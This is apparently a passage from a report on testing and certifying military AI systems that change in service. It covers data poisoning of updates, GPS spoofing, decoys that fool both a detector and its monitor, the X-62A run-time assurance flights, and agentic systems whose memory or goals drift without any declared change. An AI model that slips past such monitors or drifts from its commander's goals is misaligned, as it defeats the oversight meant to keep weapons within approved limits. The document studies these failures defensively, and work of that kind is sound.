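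The guidebook warns that a learning system may drift away from the performance its users need, or forget nearly all of its initial training. As a rough illustration, if each new lesson replaced 1% of the influence of everything learned before, the original training would keep 37% of its influence after 100 lessons and 5% after 300. Forgetting is most dangerous for rare but highly important situations, because everyday use doesn't refresh what the system learned about them. A vehicle that spends two years on peaceful patrols could lose what it learned about ambushes, and nothing on those patrols would reveal the loss.

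An adaptive system's behavior depends on its experience, so testers have to cover possible histories as well as possible inputs. If a system can encounter ten kinds of scene and learns from twelve scenes in a row, there are a trillion (10¹²) possible sequences. Each could produce a slightly different model, which would need its own 3,000 trials.

Many of those sequences will lead to nearly the same model, so testers can try a sample. But a random sample of sequences, like a random sample of inputs, can miss rare failures. If one sequence in 100,000 leaves the system with a dangerous behavior, a random sample of 3,000 will probably miss it, and the enemy can try to bring that sequence about. The enemy can also steer what the system learns and then look for an input that makes the resulting model fail.

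For a very simple learner, mathematics can replace some of the sampling. Kloft and Laskov's formulas give a limit on how far the border detector's centre can move, whatever flights the enemy chooses. Engineers have no comparably simple formula for a large neural network that learns freely. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a series of US workshops, notes that a mathematical proof relies on assumptions about the system and its surroundings, and that learning can change both after the engineers have finished the proof.

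Learning separately also turns 100 drones into 100 different systems, and the results from testing one apply less and less to the others. If the drones share what they learn, testers have fewer versions to examine, but a false lesson given to one drone can spread to all of them.

### Change that nobody declares

Some systems, such as agentic AI systems, change without any update to their model. An agentic system works towards a goal through many steps, choosing its own actions, using software tools and often keeping a memory. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing in its announcement.

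Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether present methods can support promises like this one. They screened 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed about a dozen experts. From the practices, they identified eight assumptions that testers make about the system they are testing, and argue that agentic AI weakens all eight.

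| What testers assume | How an agentic system can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | The system chooses which sources to consult |
| They know which tools and other systems it will connect to | An ally's system joins after approval |
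| Repeated trials are independent samples of stable behaviour | Each step builds on the last, so two staffs with the same problem get different plans |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | The system's memory alters its behaviour with no new software version |
| The goal stays the same | The system reorders its own priorities |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Separate agents produce sound plans that assume different troop positions |
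| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive faster than officers can check them |

It is easy to overlook that test evidence can stop applying to a system even when its software hasn't changed. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that keeps a picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. When one officer takes over from another, the system passes on its own inferences mixed in with what the sensors observed. These inferences affect what it does next, but they weren't there during testing. Because the software version is the same, no rule requires a new test. Freezing the memory would prevent this, but then the system couldn't carry the picture from one watch to the next, which is its purpose.

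Proper adaptation is also hard to distinguish from drift in the system's goals. Another hypothetical system passes a commander's intent down to lower headquarters and adjusts priorities as the campaign develops. If it moves supplies from the northern sector to the southern one, the output looks the same whether it responded correctly to new intelligence or misread what the commander wants. Researchers have proposed early measures of goal drift, but none is standard.

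An enemy could also forge a report that leads the system to move the supplies, even if the system understands the commander perfectly. A measure of goal drift wouldn't detect this, because the goal hasn't changed.

The review covers only public documents, so secret programmes may already deal with some of these problems. Richard and colleagues reasoned from the properties of agentic systems without running tests, and they exclude ordinary classifiers like the drone's detector. Still, the assumption that evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change should fail for any system that learns in service, because the system changes whenever it learns and nobody declares it.

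According to Richard and colleagues, the main weakness is in the argument that links evidence to claims. An organisation can complete every required test, and the test records are still accurate after the system changes, but the organisation lacks a good reason to expect the system in the field to behave as the tested one did.

### The safeguards change too

Run-time assurance uses a simple, verified monitor that takes over when a complex component is about to break a stated limit. A designer could keep the monitor fixed while the model learns, but many monitors depend on the model they watch, so changing the model can affect the monitor too.

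Retraining a model changes the features that some out-of-distribution scores rely on, so a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images before the update may afterwards pass nearly everything or flag half of it. Engineers can avoid this by basing the monitor on a frozen copy of the old model, but it will then keep raising alarms at objects the new model has just learned to recognise, such as trucks under camouflage nets. If the monitor instead learns from the same data as the model, one deception may mislead both.

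The Department of Defense's AI guidebook treats a monitor as another component to test. Testers have to verify that it recognises in time when the model isn't dependable, that the switch to a backup works, that the backup can do the job, and that the parts don't interact harmfully. Most of these tests concern a particular model and monitor working together, so testers have to revisit them when either changes. If a fleet carries five versions of the model, four of the monitor and three sets of limits, there are 60 possible combinations, whereas testing each part alone would take only 12 sets of tests.

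*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) considers systems that use a learned model to predict how their surroundings will respond to their actions. It separates three tasks: noticing that conditions have changed, changing the system, and deciding whether an earlier safety claim still holds for the changed system. Succeeding at the first two doesn't show that the earlier claim still holds. There is still little direct evidence that software can automatically recertify such systems as they keep changing.

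The operators' knowledge also goes out of date when the system is updated. After months of use, an operator may know that the detector often mistakes farm trailers for supply trucks, and check those labels carefully. An update might fix that mistake and introduce another, such as confusing buses with troop carriers. The operator then spends time checking labels that are now reliable and trusts ones that no longer are. The *Assured Autonomy* workshops did not settle when an update should require recertifying the system, its operators, or both together.

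Statistics on operator behavior may not reveal the problem. Richard and colleagues point out that officers approve more of a system's recommendations when it becomes more reliable, but also when approval becomes routine. A rise in the approval rate from 80% to 98% after an update could therefore result from better software or less careful checking.

### The case against standing still

A fixed system can also be unsafe, because an enemy can change the conditions it was approved for. If a drone's detector passed 3,000 trials on bare trucks and the enemy then covers its trucks with nets, the trials are still good evidence of how the detector performs on bare trucks, but the drone will rarely encounter them.

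The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook lists among its risks systems that turn out to be deficient or exploitable because they didn't use dynamic learning when they could have. It says that trustworthy learning systems could have significant advantages over static ones in a fast-changing battle, since an enemy can predict how a static system will respond. It also lists excessive or outdated testing as a risk, since this could delay a useful capability or make it more expensive.

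Forces often need equipment to do things nobody planned. The guidebook describes the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. It also gives the hypothetical example of an autonomous aircraft that relies on GPS, built for surveillance in a minor conflict and then needed in a major one where the enemy denies GPS. If that aircraft stayed exactly as the testers approved it, the test results would still describe it, but it couldn't do the new job.

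Whether to update a detector depends on how often the enemy hides its trucks and how likely it is to spoil the update. In an invented example, a fixed detector misses 2% of bare trucks and 60% of trucks under nets. An updated detector misses 5% of both, or 80% if the enemy has spoiled the update. If the chance of that is 10%, the updated detector misses 12.5% on average (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80%). The fixed detector does worse than that when more than about 18% of the trucks have nets. If half of them do, it misses 31%, and updating is the better choice unless the enemy can spoil more than about a third of updates.

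Of the two key numbers, the share of netted trucks is easier to estimate, because analysts can check a random sample of raw video. The chance of a spoiled update depends on what the enemy tries and on whether anybody would notice, so analysts can't estimate it by sampling. Past updates that went well are weak evidence, since an enemy may save its best deception for an important day.

Changing a system might also protect it by making the enemy's discoveries go out of date, but a new version gives little protection unless it removes the flaw the enemy found or makes it much harder to find again. If an enemy needs 33 attempts to find a flaw and gets five useful looks at the drone each day, it will need about a week, so an army that updates every week could replace the detector just as the enemy finishes. But related versions tend to share weaknesses. Uesato and colleagues' guided search worked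 for this reason, and several of the later attacks on KataGo still exploited rings of stones.

Anyone who wants a system to change in service must show that its possible changes are limited, whatever the enemy shows it, and that tests or proofs cover everything within that limit. They must also show that the monitor and the operators will keep up with the changes, and that the expected gain is larger than the harm a spoiled version could do before somebody withdraws it. An average improvement in friendly trials is not enough to establish any of these points.

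People who want to keep the envelope fixed have to show that the tested conditions still resemble those in the field, and that they would notice quickly if they no longer did. They also need an acceptable plan for that case, such as grounding the drones or replacing the detector, and have to show that an enemy who found one flaw couldn't exploit it across the whole fleet before the plan took effect. Even complete test results from before the war don't answer these questions.

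## What assurance can a changing system still have?

Engineers can give a changing system some of the assurance of a fixed one by dividing it into two parts. One part can change, and no strong claims are made about it. The other part limits what the first can do. Engineers verify this second part thoroughly and then leave it unchanged, so the evidence about the limits still applies when the first part changes. Run-time assurance is the most developed form of this idea, and it has protected the crew of a fighter jet whose software changed between flights.

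### Taking over while recovery is still possible

Suppose a machine-learning controller flies a jet that must not cross a certain line on the map. Many times a second, it proposes a command, such as how fast to roll. A monitor measures how close the jet is to its limits. A switching rule determines when to override the proposed command with a verified backup manoeuvre, here a level turn away from the line, which returns the jet to safety.

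The switching rule has to act early. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, an aircraft follows a circle of radius

R = V² / (g tan φ)

where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, R is about 2.4 kilometres. A jet heading straight for the line must start turning at least that far away, plus up to 400 metres if it needs two seconds to roll into the turn. An alarm at the line itself would be correct and useless.

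Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give a general rule for this. Their software keeps simulating what would happen if the backup took over now, and calculates

h_I = min{smallest h along the simulated path, h_b at the end of it}

Here h is the margin to the nearest limit, and h_b is zero or more only if the manoeuvre ends in a condition that the backup can hold indefinitely. The aircraft can still recover while h_I is positive, but the backup has to take over completely when h_I reaches zero.

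A sudden switch at zero would jolt the aircraft, so the software blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × proposed command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β max{0, h_I})

If β is 1, for example, the backup's share λ is 5% when h_I is 3, 37% when h_I is 1, and 100% when h_I is 0.

The proof that the aircraft stays within its limits requires only one thing of the learned pilot, which is that its commands don't jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly. Engineers could retrain the pilot every night and the proof would still hold, as long as the commands still met that condition. The proof also depends on the backup, the measurements and the mathematical model of the aircraft, so engineers have to verify those again if they change.

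Singletary and colleagues tested the software in September 2024 on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Over five flights and fourteen test points, a human pilot played the untrusted component and tried to break the limits, which included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a boundary on the map. The altitude and boundary limits held every time. In one run, the software banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it inside the boundary. A level turn at that angle takes 3.9 g, close to the 4 g limit the software was also enforcing, so several limits together can leave little room to maneuver.

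The jet exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. A slightly stricter limit would have left room for these overshoots, but they show that the proof applies to the aircraft only as far as the model is accurate. Fourteen successes alone would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 19%, so most of the confidence has to come from the proof. Singletary also runs a company that develops such software.

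### A fighter with new software overnight

The X-62A is also the best public example of frequent updates to a learned component. In December 2022, AI agents flew it on 12 test flights. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), one team could update its agents with data from a flight and fly the new versions within hours. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. According to the magazine Aerospace America, engineers often made the changes overnight and loaded them while the jet was taxiing or airborne. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that the team could also switch between versions of the same agent in the air.

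In September 2023 the AI flew mock dogfights against a human in another F-16, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Nobody could prove that the agents were safe; DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes an official statement that the work came before formal verification methods for such AI existed. The team instead trained the agents to follow safety and combat training rules and tested whether they did. The school's commandant told Defense One that some of the agents' behaviour still differed from what the team expected.

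The crew's main protection was a system of "safety trips" that engineers proved in the late 1990s and left unchanged when they installed the AI. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the trips monitor more than 200 limits on the X-62A. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that things still look bad at first and then slowly improve. He also said that every one of these flights counted as low risk, no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

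The safety pilots could disengage the AI themselves. Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights, but doesn't say how often the automatic trips took over.

Much else about the testing was also controlled. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a safety analysis for a similar flight test, treats the safety trips as a second layer behind the neural network's own run-time assurance, with a human safety pilot ready to take over. It limits flights to daytime and clear weather, and requires engineers to simulate every scenario first.

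The case therefore supports the narrow claim that, with fixed limits and a pilot on board, a team can change flight software daily without making the flights more dangerous. It doesn't show that each version fought well, since officials kept the results of the dogfights secret. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors and hadn't faced contested environments or uncooperative opponents. In April 2026 the jet's AI did use live infrared data to intercept an airborne target, according to Aerospace Testing International, but nothing in the account suggests that the target tried to deceive it. In July DARPA (2026) announced AI flights in a standard F-16 without changes to the jet's core software. That aircraft also has a pilot, who can take back control with a switch. A drone has nobody on board, so its backup must finish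 the recovery alone.

### What a monitor can't check

A monitor can enforce any limit it can calculate from trustworthy measurements. The number of targets a drone has nominated is stored in its own memory, where an enemy can't easily reach it. Elapsed time is nearly as safe if the drone's clock doesn't set itself by satellite. Altitude can come from air pressure or a radar altimeter. Position is harder, because it often comes from satellite signals that an enemy can spoof. If a drone must stay 2 kilometres from a border and a spoofer shifts its measured position by 3 kilometres, the drone can be a kilometre across the border while its measured position is still 2 kilometres inside.

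Engineers can allow for spoofing by widening the margin. If an inertial sensor would expose any false shift in position of more than 500 metres, they can move the limit another 500 metres back from the border. The drone can then operate in less territory, but the claim about the border still holds against any spoofer the inertial check would catch.

The margin above an altitude floor is the measured height minus the permitted minimum, but no formula gives a margin for an object's identity, such as whether it is a tank. To check identity, a monitor would need its own classifier, which would be as hard to verify as the one it supervises. If both classifiers use the same thermal image, a heated dummy deceives both. A backup manoeuvre also cannot undo a strike, so the switching rule has to act while the weapon can still be recalled, and the object's identity may still be in doubt at that point.

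One drawback of run-time assurance, according to the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, is that a safety boundary in many dimensions is hard to define and to check in real time. To set such a boundary for a strike, engineers would have to define "civilian" in terms of sensor readings.

Limits on how much a system may do still reduce the harm when it misidentifies a target. If each drone may nominate three targets on each flight, an enemy who completely fools its detector causes at most three wrong nominations per flight. But 100 drones flying once a day could make 300 wrong nominations a day, so the fleet needs its own limit. The fleet could pause all nominations after analysts reject five in a row, although an enemy could then use cheap decoys to trigger the pause.

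### Civil aviation's frozen models

Since a monitor leaves so much unchecked, an authority also needs evidence about the learned model itself. So far, civil aviation keeps the model frozen in service. Its first dedicated standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, is still in draft. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies writing the standard, the first issue covers only models that engineers train offline on labelled examples and that don't adapt afterwards. The presentation lists excluding online learning as one of the ways the standard limits risk.

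The draft also stops at assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, so it doesn't cover functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) reports the same two restrictions in guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Engineers may still retrain a model on the ground, but SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either both correct and qualified, or neither. A retrained model would presumably have to qualify again.

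The two bodies aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed a target of 31 December. It also listed a report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for mid-2027. A model trained this way can still be frozen in service, and none of the planned titles concerns learning in flight. The first issue also leaves out information security, so it helps little against an enemy who tries to mislead the model.

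These documents concern aircraft equipment and air traffic systems, not targeting. The X-62A team got permission to fly on different grounds, because the crew's safety didn't depend on the model being right. An army can't make that case for a vehicle detector, where a wrong label is itself the danger.

### Claims small enough to support

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the Pentagon might handle systems that change. Kapusta works for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and most of the co-authors work for the Pentagon's AI office. Developers first write down their claims and a plan for supporting them. They then gather evidence until the responsible people accept the case, and maintain the case for as long as the system is in use. The overall claim is that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk when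 used within its defined scope.

In the maintenance phase, retraining counts as a modification that someone must request and someone else must review. Units must verify which version they are running. Assessors reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone finds a new risk. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave the criteria open, so an army still has to decide what counts as a major change and how many errors it will accept.

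Richard and colleagues, who found that present methods can't support broad claims about agentic systems, think some narrower ones are still within reach if the methods mature:

- The system works in one stated role, under stated conditions.
- Testers can recognise a bad plan from the steps that led to it, even when the final answer looks acceptable.
- Fixed rules block certain actions before the system carries them out.
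- Testers know how much the system's behaviour varies when they repeat the same task.

Variation between identical runs makes it harder to tell whether an update changed a system's behavior. If a planning agent departs from its usual route in 10% of repeated runs with nothing changed, then 12 departures in 100 runs of an updated version are no evidence that the update altered anything.

The guidebook's task-based certification fits the claim about a stated role. Testers certify an autonomous system for one task at a time, much as human trainees qualify step by step. A drone might be approved to map roads and, separately, to report vehicles. If different software does each job, changing the vehicle detector does not affect the mapping approval. Richard and colleagues warn that such boundaries are easier to draw for driving, where designers can list weather, roads and speeds in advance, than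 for a contested military operation.

One proposal for systems that keep learning is to freeze the layers that choose actions and let only designated parts adapt. Another is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system and replay some of each mission's inputs through it. If the copy and the fielded system normally disagree on 3% of images but disagree on 12% this week, the fielded system has drifted from the approved version. The comparison doesn't show which of them is right, and it misses a decoy that fools both, because they still agree.

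### Approving changes in advance

An authority can approve a plan that permits certain changes as long as they pass stated tests, so it doesn't have to consider every update from scratch. US regulators already use this approach for medical devices. For the drone's vehicle detector, a plan might allow retraining on new images with the same network, camera and labels. A new label, a lower minimum height or a different camera would need a new decision. The plan should also restrict where the images come from, because an enemy could poison an update that meets all the other conditions.

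Regression tests should include rare cases, such as ambulances in snow. If the new version gets all 60 independent examples in an archive right, that supports only an error rate below about 5%. Comparing versions image by image gives more information. Suppose the new version fails on five images that the old one got right and corrects none of the old one's errors. If the two were equally good, all five differences would favor the old version only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). This comparison works only if engineers didn't choose the images because the old version passed them. They also need to hold back some images from development, or they will gradually tune the detector to the test.

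The tests have to cover the assembled system as well as the new part. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two AI models, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time.

**Adversarial tests** need a team that is free to change its methods as it learns. Kapusta and colleagues describe how separate checks can miss an attack. Security testers look for familiar software flaws and a safety board checks the machinery, but neither tries a printed pattern that makes a robot swerve. After an update, the team can quickly rerun its stored attacks, then search for new ones. The National Academies recommend testing the monitor in the same way, by simulating a backdoor attack that makes the model fail and checking whether the monitor detects it.

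If the team finds nothing, it should report how hard it tried. Suppose it made 2,000 attempts to hide a truck from the detector, and the enemy learns something useful from 20 encounters a day. The enemy would need 100 days to make as many attempts, or far less time if it captures a drone. It may also be luckier or cleverer than the team.

Staged release limits the damage from faults that testing misses. An army might first install the new version on 5 of its 100 drones, which together film 200 vehicles a day. If the version misses 40 of those vehicles instead of the usual 10, analysts who check the raw video will know within a day. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sightings, they would need 15 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An enemy who already knows of a weakness can also wait to exploit it until all 100 drones run the new version.

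Units can reinstall the old version if something goes wrong, but the army presumably had a reason to replace it. If the enemy's nets defeated the old version, they will defeat it again once it is reinstalled. The release plan should therefore specify what the drones may do after a rollback, such as recording video without nominating targets.

**Expiry dates** address evidence that goes stale even when nobody has changed the system. Richard and colleagues want the conditions for expiry set in advance and a named owner for each remaining uncertainty. If an enemy changes its disguises at random, every T days on average, the chance that tests still match field conditions after t days is e^(−t/T). With T at 60 days, the chance falls to 80% after 13 days and to 50% after 42, so an authority that wants to stay above 80% would have to renew the evidence about every two weeks. Some events should invalidate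 the evidence immediately, such as the loss of a drone that the enemy may have recovered.

### One update, claim by claim

Suppose engineers retrain the detector to recognise trucks under insulating nets. They change the model's weights and nothing else. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence for the old version | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays in its area and above 80 metres | Verified monitor and flight tests | Survives |
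| It nominates at most three vehicles a flight | Inspection of fixed code outside the model | Survives |
| It labels each image within 0.1 seconds | Timing tests on the drone's chip | Needs a short retest |
| It misses at most 1 bare truck in 100 | 7,200 stored images, 300 for each condition | Needs a rerun |
| It labels at most 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 as military | 3,000 independent trials | Needs a rerun and new trials with nets |
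| It finds at least 9 in 10 trucks under nets | None | Needs new trials |
| Its alarm for unfamiliar images passes 95% of familiar ones | Threshold set on the old model's features | Lapses until engineers reset and test it |
| No paint scheme the red team tried hides a truck | 2,000 attempts on the old version | Lapses |
| Operators catch most wrong labels | An exercise with the old version | Lapses |

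The two surviving claims depend on the model actually being separate from the limits. If the new model needs more computing time and shares a chip with the monitor, the monitor may react late. Engineers would then have to test the monitor again or give it its own chip.

To show that the detector finds nine in ten netted trucks, testers need 29 independent trucks with no misses, or 46 with one miss. The claim about civilian vehicles is much harder to restore because it would take 3,000 separate trials with netted civilian vehicles, which few armies could arrange in a week. With 300 trials, testers could claim at most 1 error in 100. The authority might accept that for a while if analysts confirm every netted vehicle from a second source.

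Operators can practise on a day's worth of images with known answers, which would also show whether they still catch the detector's mistakes. The red team's search takes longest. If it lasts two weeks and the enemy changes disguise every 60 days on average, the enemy will have changed disguise again before release in about one update in five.

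## What do military rules and the law of war require when a system changes?

When engineers retrain a weapon's detector to recognize targets under a new disguise, someone has to decide whether the existing permission to use the weapon still applies. The armed force's regulations determine who decides and on what evidence. International law limits what the force may attack, whichever version of the software it is using.

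The best-known regulation is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and suggest them. If the drone with the thermal camera carried a missile, it would be semi-autonomous when an operator picked each truck and autonomous when the software did. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to the drone without the missile.

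Decision-support software such as Maven also seems to fall outside the directive, which exempts systems that aren't weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Otherwise, an update to the software that chooses a target may get less scrutiny than an update to the missile that hits it.

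### Which changes need a new approval

Directive 3000.09 requires testing to show that weapons work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It lists jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure, so a weapon spent on a decoy has failed even if every part worked. Under the directive's definition, minimising failures doesn't mean getting the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

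An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend a base against incoming missiles. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that the original approval no longer covers it. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so retraining a model may or may not require new approvals.

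Smaller changes still require tests to confirm that critical safety features haven't got worse. These provisions don't mention machine learning, and some fit it badly. For example, the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests of each new or revised "operating state", meaning a variable that describes the system's status. A retrained detector may have the same states as before (searching, tracking, reporting) but label trucks differently, and testers who looked only for new states would miss the change.

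Suppose senior officials have approved an autonomous version of the drone for attacking bare military trucks in open country. The directive would probably apply to later changes as follows.

| Change | Probable requirement |
|---|---|
| A commander bars flights over snow | Nothing new |
| Engineers retrain the detector to find the same trucks under nets | Tests and a legal review; new senior approval if the difference is substantial |
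| Engineers add buses to the list of targets | New senior approval, tests and a legal review |
| A commander wants to use the drone in a city | New senior approval |
| The enemy brings in heated decoys, and nobody changes the drone | Monitoring, which should lead to more tests |
| The drone retrains itself during a mission | The same tests as for other changes, which nobody can run before the change takes effect |

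The heated decoys expose a gap in the rules. The rule on renewed senior approval covers modified weapons, so when an enemy adopts a new trick, an unmodified weapon must be retested but does not clearly need to be approved again. The officials who approve a weapon could close this gap by writing their assumptions about the enemy into the original approval.

The directive also requires testers to confirm that the weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before fielding, officials must verify that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. A weapon that could not be updated in time would fail this requirement even if it had performed well in trials.

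### Who may widen the limits

Under the directive, commanders must use a weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. They can narrow its limits on their own authority, but they can't widen them past what the approval covers. If a supervised gun is exempt from senior review for shooting down drones over a base, a commander can't set it to fire at people without that review.

The largest expansion of a system's operating envelope would be to let software choose targets that an operator used to choose. This turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, so it needs senior approval unless an exemption applies, even if the code doesn't change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, now envisages AI initiating actions while humans monitor it. The doctrine calls for unambiguous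 ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but an update must still meet the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

The maker of a detector may also be able to update it remotely. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The same requirement covers adversaries, but contracts can't prevent them from poisoning the training data.

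A Pentagon software instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Retraining changes a model's weights, which aren't code in the ordinary sense, so the instruction may require human approval for ten new lines of AI-generated code but not for retraining that changes how a detector recognizes trucks.

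The rules themselves are changing. NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one.

A critic quoted by Small Wars Journal objects that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without asking Congress. A statute would be harder to change. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in June a Senate committee approved a defence bill with a framework for autonomous weapons that emphasises human judgment and responsibility. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

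### What testers must do about learning

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), Manual 5000.101, is more specific about learned models. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. It must contain both familiar and out-of-distribution samples, and it should grow over time. For the drone, testers could photograph their own trucks under nets before an enemy uses nets to hide its trucks. Tests of how well a system survives attack must include poisoning and evasion attacks.

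Test plans must state when, how and how often engineers train the model, and how each change in performance relates to earlier tests. Testers must also describe the behaviour that emerges as a system "learns and changes its behavior" in response to its inputs. This comes close to a rule for online learning, but it sets no limit on how far the behaviour may change. Each programme manager writes the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding, and a manager under pressure to deliver could write them so that few updates require new tests.

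The manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore doesn't cover a language-model agent that offers a commander options, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover the agent either if it isn't part of a weapon. The exclusion accurately reflects the state of testing, but the Pentagon is fielding such agents before the procedures exist.

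Practice may also lag behind the rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But monitoring is the directive's main safeguard when an enemy changes and the weapon doesn't, and it only works if someone is assigned to do it.

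The UK Ministry of Defence takes a broader approach in JSP 936. It declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because compliance depends on how a system works and on choices that people may make at any point in its life, so an update can make a compliant system non-compliant. The policy is based on meaningful human control, and each organisation has a senior officer for responsible AI. But the ministry calls the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply, which gives them more flexibility than a fixed list of approvals would.

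### When is an updated weapon a new weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state does the review itself and doesn't have to publish it. The United Kingdom has joined the protocol. The United States hasn't, but the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the department intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

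Article 36 doesn't define "new". A 2006 International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) guide also counts a weapon as new if a state modifies it after it has passed a review. Taken literally, this would require 52 reviews a year for a detector that engineers retrain every week.

The argument for fewer reviews is that retraining usually doesn't change a weapon's warhead, range or intended targets. Lawyers assess whether the weapon's expected use would be lawful, and on this view the answer shouldn't depend on every adjustment to its software.

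The comparison with a rifle fails when the software chooses the target. Suppose lawyers accepted a weapon partly because tests showed that it mistook at most 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. After an update, the weapon finds more trucks under nets but mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 200. If it examines 2,000 civilian vehicles in a month, the expected number of mistakes rises from at most 2 to 10. No treaty sets a permitted error rate, so neither figure is lawful or unlawful in itself, but the lawyers' conclusion relied on an error rate that the weapon no longer meets.

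Small updates can together have the same effect. If each of ten updates raises the error rate by a fifth, none may look substantial, but the error rate ends up about six times as high (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). Reviewers therefore need to compare each version with the last one that lawyers examined, rather than with the previous version.

It would make sense to repeat the legal review when an update could change a fact the lawyers relied on, such as the kinds of target, where the system is used, the error rate for civilian objects or the operator's ability to call off an attack. Lawyers could list those facts in the original review. They would then repeat the review if a detector had learned to recognise buses, but not if the system had only been given a faster chip.

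### When the enemy looks civilian

The law of war permits most battlefield deception. Additional Protocol I names camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses, which would cover striped trucks, inflatable tanks and the false radio call at Pokrovsk. It forbids perfidy, which is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming the law's protection, for example by pretending to be a civilian. Soldiers who ride in an ordinary bus only to escape notice aren't clearly guilty of perfidy, but they may be if they use the disguise to open fire.

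A disguise doesn't change an object's legal status, so a van that carries shells to the front is a military objective even if its crew has painted a bakery's name on the side. The attacker still has duties, even if the enemy breaks the rules. The rule of distinction allows forces to direct attacks only at military objectives. The rule of precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires them to treat the person as one, and it has a similar presumption for buildings such as houses and schools.

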